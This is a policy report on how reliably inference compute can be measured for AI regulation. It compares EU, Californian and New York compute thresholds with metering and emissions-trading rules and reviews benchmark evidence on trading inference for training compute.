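# Measuring inference compute reliably enough to regulate AI by it

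## What inference compute is and what makes a number fit for regulation

Inference is the running of an AI model after its training. A chatbot's reply is inference, and so is the work of a coding assistant that runs overnight inside the company that built it. Inference compute is the amount of computation all this takes. Regulators have mostly looked at training compute, the computation that goes into building a model: the European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication.)

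In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it computed for longer on each problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains what this means for regulation. A user can spend, say, 1,000 times as much computation on a hard mathematical problem as on an easy question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't reflect that difference. Some people therefore propose that regulators count inference compute as well, but whether that can work depends on how well it can be measured.

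### From prompt to answer

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. It works on tokens, which are units of text that are often a word or part of one. The calculation uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The first stage, prefill, processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together because none of them has to wait for another. In each of its layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which let it take that token into account when it processes later ones, a mechanism called attention. The computer keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and this key-value cache gets large. *Understanding Bottlenecks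 for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly a short novel, would take up about 50 gigabytes.

After prefill comes decode, in which the model generates its answer token by token. The cache reduces the computation needed at each step. *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of energy efficiency, explains that attention computation grows with the square of the length in prefill, but only in proportion to the length for each token of decode. Decode is limited by memory, because for each token the chip has to fetch the weights and the whole cache, and it does very little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Use of a chip's compute units can fall below 1% in this phase, according to *LLaMCAT* (2025). Operators can raise it by decoding for many users at once,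 so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. But each user has a separate cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attention remains limited by memory however many users share the chip.

So an occupied chip may be doing almost no arithmetic, and how long an answer occupies it depends partly on other users' requests. The amount of arithmetic can also vary, even when two customers send the same prompt a minute apart. Many services put the same long instructions at the start of every conversation. With prefix caching, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes, the computer keeps the keys and values for those instructions and skips their prefill the next time.

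Models like o1 also write reasoning tokens before the answer, which the company often hides from the user. Each reasoning token takes a decode step, just as an answer token does, so counting only the visible text can miss most of the compute.

### Where training ends

In training, the computer runs the model on text and then also works out how to adjust each weight. Training therefore takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, according to the estimate in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Inside an AI company, the two are hard to separate, because much of what happens between the first training run and a model's release consists of running models.

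Synthetic data generation is the clearest case of inference being counted as training. A company has an existing model write proofs, programs or essays, then trains a new model on the best of them. The existing model produces all of this text by ordinary decoding, but Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute because its purpose is to make a model more capable.

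Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate. The model writes many trial answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the trial answers is physically inference, but it would seem to count as training under the logic of Recital 111. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for companies to disclose how they divide their compute, classify it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents.

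Those agents are harder still to classify. An agent that repairs billing software is ordinary business use, but the same agent may also write code for the next training run. The amounts are no longer trivial. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log whether each inference job feeds into training. They include customer traffic because a company can also train on conversations that customers paid for.

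In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first long run in which a model learns to predict text, partly because fine-tuning usually took only around 1% as much compute. Later stages of training now use much more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* put the growth of compute for reasoning training at roughly tenfold every three to five months. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. Including or excluding these later stages can now change a model's training compute total by up to a factor of two.

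Inference also covers more than serving customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and the company estimates that less than a third of it went on customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). R&D compute spending itself covers several kinds of work, including experiments, synthetic data and models that companies train but never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A rule that counted only customer traffic would miss any inference done for R&D.

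### Four units, one answer

A regulator could measure inference compute in any of four ways. Operations, measured in FLOP, are the additions and multiplications the chips carry out. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads and writes. Accelerator-hours are the number of AI chips allocated to a job multiplied by the hours it holds them, whether or not the chips are busy. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the electricity the equipment draws.

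Suppose that a model uses a trillion parameters for every token and gives an answer of 1,000 tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, gives both as rough figures for a GPT-4-class model. At about two operations per parameter per token, the answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP), not counting the prompt. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so at peak the answer would take one second of one chip's time. At 10% utilisation, or a tenth of the peak rate, it takes ten seconds, or 0.0028 accelerator-hours. (A model this size would have to be spread over many chips, but their time adds up to the same total.) At Epoch AI's figure of 1,275 watts of server power per H100, the answer uses about 3.6 watt-hours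 before cooling.

If utilisation falls to 5%, as it might at three in the morning when few other users share the chips, the answer takes 0.0056 accelerator-hours and, assuming the server's power stays the same, 7.2 watt-hours. The token and operation counts do not change. If the model instead writes 9,000 reasoning tokens before the answer, all four totals rise tenfold, although the user still sees 1,000 tokens.

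### What a regulator might do with the number

The simplest way to regulate by a compute figure is to set a threshold above which duties begin, such as notifying an authority or testing the model. The figure only has to show which side of the threshold a case falls on, and regulators can set thresholds far apart. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would require developers to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP and would ban those above 10²⁴. With thresholds a hundredfold apart, an error of a factor of two matters only for runs close to one of them.

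For inference, the bigger problem is deciding what to add up. A training run ends, but a company can run a model for years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that pace, the trillion-parameter model above would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days, even if it answered only easy questions. A threshold for each task would instead catch long reasoning. But as Forethought's essay objects, the duty would then depend on how somebody uses the model as well as on the model itself, which makes the rule harder to write.

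A cap on one use of compute, or on its share of the total, needs a much finer measurement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests compute allocation as a figure for the public to follow. The blog version of Larsen and Dean's (2026) reallocation proposal considers a 15% cap on compute for research that makes models more capable. Under that cap, mislabelling 5% of a company's total compute would create an error equal to a third of the allowance. Measuring a share does reduce errors from units. If a company rates its chips 20% too high and uses the same chips for everything, the error inflates the numerator and denominator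 equally and cancels out, but errors from wrong labels or from compute missing from the total remain.

Under an international pause on training, inspectors would have to check that a data centre runs models and does not train them. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. Such a check might not need to measure a site's total compute, but it has to detect training that uses a small share of the chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chips running at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins, in about 15 days. A meter accurate to 1% of the site's total would not reliably detect that run.

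### Five tests

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features: it tracks risk, it is easy to measure, it is hard to circumvent, companies can calculate it before deployment, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold based on it spares small firms. Inference compute does not automatically have these features. For example, nobody can calculate before release how much people will use a model. Five tests seem right for judging a number meant to determine legal duties on inference.

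A number fit for regulation must first be valid, meaning that it tracks what the rule is for, whether that is dangerous capability, harm or the pace of research. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the link is looser for deployment, because some uses and even some individual users are far more dangerous than others.

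Accuracy is how close the reported number is to the true one, so assessing it requires agreement on how the true number is defined. Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring even training compute. This did not worry them much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so they expected the details of the method to hardly matter. Their argument is reasonable for a threshold but weak for a 15% cap.

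The third test is comparability, which means that the same activity at two companies should give the same number. Token counts do poorly on this test. Sastry and colleagues point out that a token from a large model takes more compute to produce than one from a small model, and that many tokens from a small model can sometimes match a few from a large one. Whatever the unit, the result also depends on the system boundary, which determines what equipment and activity a measurement includes. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts, so it counts this compute for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It says this choice may change its estimates by 10–25%.

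A number is verifiable if an outsider can confirm it without taking the company's word for it. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also calls compute quantifiable. Both are referring mainly to hardware, meaning the number of chips, their speed, their memory, and the links between them. An inspector who counts the chips in a building learns the most they could have computed, which may be far more than they did compute.

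The last test is whether the number resists manipulation when a company gains by changing it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology in production, but none was adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is somewhat protected because a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. Many ways of manipulating inference figures don't weaken the model. For example, a company can log an internal agent's work as customer service without changing how the agent runs.

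## What existing rules count and how much error they allow

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York all base their compute thresholds on training, so no company yet has a legal duty that depends on how much inference it runs. The training rules are still useful because their drafters had to decide what counts, how to estimate it and how wrong the estimate may be, and anyone who writes a rule for inference will face the same decisions. Some of the training rules also already count a good deal of inference.

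### What the European Union counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable or far-reaching. On paper, then, a model misclassified because its compute figure was too high or too low can still be reclassified.

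The Act sets a compute threshold but no method for counting compute towards it. The European Commission (2025) supplied one in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In general, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. There is also a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video usually counts as general-purpose. For that threshold, providers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two official totals, depending on which threshold its provider is checking.

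The broad rule includes inference that produces training data. If a company trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. This compute comes from forward passes, which are single runs of the model's calculation and also happen when the model answers a user. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

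Generating training data can take more compute than the training itself. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and the company keeps the best tenth to train a model one-tenth the size. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the solutions takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over the 100 billion chosen tokens adds only 6 × 10²² FLOP. Inference therefore makes up 97% of the compute counted as training at this stage.

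The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as long as they are purely diagnostic
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in making synthetic data
- training a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation
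- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations during training to save memory

Most of these exclusions are sensible individually, but several depend on something other than the computation. In the example above, the company could remove 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its total by publishing its trillion tokens, even though the computation would be the same. Discarded samples count if they came from a successful batch but not if the whole batch was a failed experiment, and the company decides whether to call it one. Training a reward model is exempt, but running it to score millions of trial answers seems to count under the general rule. It's also unclear whether the compute used to generate old customer conversations counts if the company later trains on them. A model generated half of that text and the text isn't public,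 but nobody generated it for training.

An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for the synthetic-data requirement to be removed. It argues that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix, so the compute spent on generating it has no direct connection to the data that the model learns from. This is a fair complaint about record-keeping but a weaker argument for leaving the compute out, because a developer who keeps only the best tenth of a dataset still needs all of it to be generated first.

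Any list of inclusions and exclusions gives companies a reason to rearrange their work so that they comply technically while getting around the rule's purpose. Four outside experts warned of this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*). They recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. They also admitted that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared.

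### Two methods and a 30% margin

Providers can estimate training compute in two ways. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak rate in FLOP/s and their average utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Using a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

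The architecture-based method estimates compute from the model's design instead of from the chips used. For many large language models, the formula simplifies to 6 × parameters × training tokens. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer knows both inputs well, whereas chip utilisation is often a guess. The Commission's own H100 example assumes 50% utilisation, a figure carried over from a different model. If the real utilisation was 35%, the total would be 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 30% lower.

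Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission justifies this partly on the grounds that providers have to make the estimate before the large training run starts, because their duty to notify begins once they know that the model will cross the threshold. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

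With a 30% margin, two honest companies could report figures that differ by almost a factor of two for the same amount of compute. If a run took 10²⁵ FLOP, one company could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ and another 1.4 × 10²⁵, and the true value would be within 30% of each reported figure. The Commission still asks for two significant figures, even though the true value behind a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

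This is tolerable for a threshold but less so when a duty depends on a ratio. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If both companies' estimates are off by 30% in opposite directions, a reported ratio of 33% could be anything from 18% to 62%. The errors may not cancel, because a different company measures each part.

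The two methods can also disagree when a provider reports honestly. To save memory, developers often have their chips repeat some calculations during training instead of storing the results. Hardware measurements of utilisation include these repeated calculations, but the Commission excludes them, so a provider who uses those measurements will report too much. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A provider who trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit peak will report about half the true figure, unless it also measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak.

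Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to require both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate from every provider, and to use disagreements between them to catch misreporting. If a company reports half its real number of training tokens, its architecture-based estimate halves. To make the hardware-based estimate match, it has to hide chips or hours, or claim 20% utilisation when it got 40%. A figure that low on an expensive run would invite questions. The Commission did not adopt the idea and lets providers pick one method.

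Dual reporting would be a much weaker check on inference. Chips often do very little arithmetic while they generate answers, so an inspector would have little reason to suspect a low utilisation figure. A company could hide most of its tokens and attribute the low figure to long conversations and low demand at night.

Erben and colleagues also suggested using cloud providers' records, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But they thought comprehensive verification would probably be limited without new legal frameworks or international agreements. Without a standard method of measurement, an inspector who disagreed with a company's number would also have no agreed procedure for challenging it.

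### What American laws count

The American thresholds go back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who possessed a training cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. An outsider can check a cluster threshold like this by counting chips, regardless of what the chips are doing.

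The order set its threshold for models as a total number of operations and its threshold for clusters in operations per second, and people still confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, traces the American thresholds to the order but spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second, the unit the order used only for clusters.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, kept the order's 10²⁶ figure and its words "integer or floating-point". The law's text, as reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Including integer operations would matter even more for inference, because companies often convert a finished model's weights to integers to make it cheaper to run, and a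 rule that counted only floating-point operations could miss that work entirely.

SB 53 sets no estimation method or margin of error. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so a model's total could be below 10²⁶ in California but above it under the Commission's rules. Developers don't have to publish the number. The transparency report they must release with each new frontier model covers topics such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not compute.

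Legislators also removed provisions that might have checked the figure. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. An annual review remains. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it has to consider how simple they are, whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

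New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The Commission, by contrast, lets developers leave the parent model's training compute out of a distilled model's total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that moved it closer to SB 53.

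CSIS notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have covered compute providers. Leaving providers out makes a developer's chip use harder to measure, because a cloud company's billing records are one of the few sources on it that the developer did not write.

### How silent the rules are on inference

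Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice, and labelled each of them "silent" on inference. The label is correct about what triggers a duty, and it also fits SB 53, because no amount of inference on a finished model moves the model across any of these thresholds. Benchmark evidence is needed to judge whether that makes the thresholds poor guides to capability.

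The rules do count some inference. The Commission requires companies to count the inference compute they use to produce private training data, including data they discard. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that covers generating the trial answers or only the weight updates that follow. A developer subject to these rules therefore already needs some way to log inference jobs and sort them by purpose, which is most of what it would need to report inference compute separately.

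Other duties depend on a model being used but don't require measuring how much. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In the EU, the number of registered users is one of the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk. User numbers are a very rough proxy for inference compute, since a user who runs a thousand agents overnight counts the same as one who asks for a recipe.

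California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state released expert recommendations that include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A cap has to limit some quantity, and inference compute spent on AI research is an obvious candidate, but no existing rule defines it.

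### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026, the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed a lower threshold for federal law. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

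Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices, according to its head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Politico obtained the draft in October (*Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, TechSpot, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected almost immediately. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

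He returned to the subject on 30 November and argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks has a point if compute is the only test. At the peak rate and utilisation in the Commission's H100 example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million, which plenty of startups can raise. But few startups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research, so if the bill keeps the framework's financial tests, most of them would be exempt until they grew very large. The financial tests are also easier to verify, because auditors already check companies' revenue and spending.

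Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed to the opposite problem in late 2026, when he said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, SB 53 would not require transparency reports for most models from one of the three leading AI companies.

McCandlish's statement seems to conflict with the figure of 10²⁷ for leading models, though both could be true. "Most" of a year's models includes small ones, and companies may differ in how much compute they use. One number may also include reinforcement learning or synthetic data that the other leaves out. Without published totals and a common counting rule, outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold gap reflects differences in compute rather than in counting.

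Measurement error matters little in this dispute because the proposed thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so nobody needs to know compute to within 30%. The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they proposed a review twice a year. Anthropic is more worried about missing a dangerous model, and notes in its framework that the compute needed to train one may fall over time.

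### Quantities that regulators already measure

Governments already base charges and penalties on measured quantities, and their rules show how much error is allowed when people with opposing interests have to accept the result. In the most familiar case, electricity, the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive divides meters into classes. At ordinary temperatures and loads, a class A meter, the basic household type, may be wrong by up to 3.5%, a class B meter by 2% and a class C meter by 0.7%. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which writes model rules for national authorities, sets basic limits from 2% to 0.2% in its recommendation R 46. The OIML limits look stricter partly because they apply under reference conditions, with allowances for temperature and other disturbances added separately.

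Besides setting a tolerance, the rules require an independent body to approve each type of meter before sale. The manufacturer must secure the parts and software that affect the measurement so that tampering leaves evidence, and the customer must not be able to reset the running total. In traceable calibration, laboratories test meters against reference instruments that they have checked against more accurate ones, in a chain that ends at a national standard.

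The directive also forbids manufacturers to exploit the permitted error or build meters that systematically favour one side. A manufacturer can't make all its meters read 3% high, even if an error of 3% is allowed. The Commission's 30% margin for AI compute has no such condition. A company that believes its run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁴, which is within the margin but below the threshold.

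Emissions trading is perhaps a closer parallel to AI compute, because the company does the measuring. In the EU's system, power stations and factories must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They usually calculate the tonnes from the fuel they burn, much as a developer might calculate operations from tokens. For standard fuels, the rules allow an uncertainty of 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% or 1.5% in the yearly quantity, depending on the tier. Sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year normally have to meet the strictest tier, because a small percentage error there is a lot of carbon. Operators must calibrate their instruments regularly, and an accredited outside verifier checks every annual report. Errors count as material if they exceed 2% of a large site's emissions or 5% of a smaller site's.

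An AI rule could use similar tiers. A company far below a threshold could use a rough estimate, and the largest operators would have to measure properly. This would also weaken Sacks's complaint about the cost to small firms.

The third case is a warning about tests that a product can detect. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test from cues such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The laboratory's analysers were accurate, but they measured emissions only with the controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by using portable analysers on the road.

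Companies could use the same trick on inference measurements, and more easily, since changing a software setting takes much less work than re-engineering a diesel engine. Suppose an inspector measures a data centre's operations per token for a week and multiplies the result by the year's token count. The company can route traffic to a smaller model or shorten the model's reasoning that week, then go back to normal.

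After the scandal the EU added on-road tests. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones, so from 2020 the EU let new cars emit up to 43% more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory limit. It later cut this allowance to 10%. Regulators accepted the less precise on-road measurements because they had learned so little about real driving from the laboratory tests.

| Quantity | Permitted error | Who or what checks it |
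|---|---|---|
| AI training compute, EU guidelines | 30% of the reported estimate | The provider's own judgement and documentation |
| AI training compute, California's SB 53 | None stated | No routine check |
| Electricity, EU household meter (class A) | 3.5% at ordinary temperatures and loads | Approved, secured meter with traceable calibration |
| Electricity, OIML classes A to D | 2% to 0.2% under reference conditions | Type approval and testing by national authorities |
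| Fuel burned, EU emissions trading | 7.5% to 1.5%, depending on the tier | Calibrated instruments and a yearly outside verifier |
| Nitrogen oxides on the road, EU cars | 43% above the laboratory limit from 2020, later 10% | Portable analyser during real driving |

The AI margin is about nine times as wide as the margin for a household electricity meter. The EU's first allowance for on-road car tests was wider still, so the width alone would not rule out regulation. The more serious difference, shown in the last column, is that nobody has a reference value to compare a provider's estimate with. The 30% reflects the provider's confidence in its own arithmetic, and nobody can show that an estimate is outside that margin without redoing the whole calculation from the company's records.

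Calibration may be the easiest missing piece to supply. A standards laboratory could publish a set of AI workloads whose operations it has counted exactly, and companies could test their measuring tools on them. A sealed meter is harder because the operator controls the software that reads and reports a chip's activity, and software also determines which jobs the chip runs. California has begun to develop independent inspection. Recent laws there create a state registry for AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to the governor's office. These auditors will need a standard for counting compute before they can say that a company has counted it wrongly.

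## How closely inference compute tracks capability in benchmark data

A standard for counting inference compute would help only if the count tracks a capability that regulators care about, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Most of the public evidence on this comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Capability on these benchmarks usually rises with inference compute, up to a point, but the size of the gain varies so much between models and tasks that a single legal threshold is hard to defend.

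### Two ways around a training threshold

Ord argues that inference could weaken training thresholds both before and after a model's release. After release, a company could take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the legal thresholds, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, so that it performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. Forethought's earlier version of the essay includes a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. This roughly fits the example, because 10,000 times the inference is four tenfold increases, which are worth about 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training and would take the model from 10²⁴ to nearly 10²⁷.

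No company could greatly increase inference compute for every customer, because if each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. But somebody who wants help with a chemical weapon needs a strong model for only a few tasks, and Ord suggests that people might use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on those. The main limit is that performance often stops improving with extra compute, though companies have been raising the point at which this happens. On the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

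Before release, a company can use inference to make better training data by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeating the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. At the end of training, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched possible moves and 3,055 when it played without searching, which is about the level of a human professional. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company make this work for language models, and that it might stall quickly. The EU already counts such inference as training compute, but its threshold brings oversight only once a company puts the model on the market, so a much stronger model could exist inside a company without regulators knowing.

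Benchmarks can test the claim about deployment fairly directly. They are much less useful for testing the claim about training data, because the inference improves a later model and outsiders can't see how much of it was used for that. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial support for that second claim. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and smaller models make it cheaper to generate training data. But they are also cheaper to serve to customers, which would be reason enough to build them.

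### The exchange rate

To test the deployment claim, Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparison used GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by how many tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this separately for models with different amounts of training compute.

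On GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

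Both numbers fit a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that developers could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. But the match is weaker than it seems, because Villalobos and Atkinson estimated computation while Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and a smaller model does less computation per token. If both groups of models had the most efficient size for their training compute, those with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters, and 14 times the tokens would take only 4.5 times the computation.

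Real models don't follow that recipe closely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that ratio, the GPQA-Diamond gap would be about tenfold. Measured in operations, saving one order of magnitude of training compute may therefore require only 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude more inference compute. That is at or below the bottom of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and would make inference a better substitute for training than it appears from the headline figure.

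Other published rates add little independent support because most of them rely on the same 2023 study. Ord cites it for the claim that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) use it in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* to estimate that 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save about 2 orders of training compute. They say that 5 to 6 extra orders can save 3 to 4 for mathematics and coding.

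The two gpt-oss models also show how much the rate depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation with a customer, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from extra inference on harder tasks. If so, training thresholds would remain most reliable for the abilities that worry regulators most. Each rate comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the pattern could easily change with more data.

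Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the best score on most of the benchmarks came at a larger token count than before. The gain per token showed no steady trend over time. At any given token count, models with more training compute still did better, which is the best evidence that training thresholds remain useful.

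### What the curves can't show

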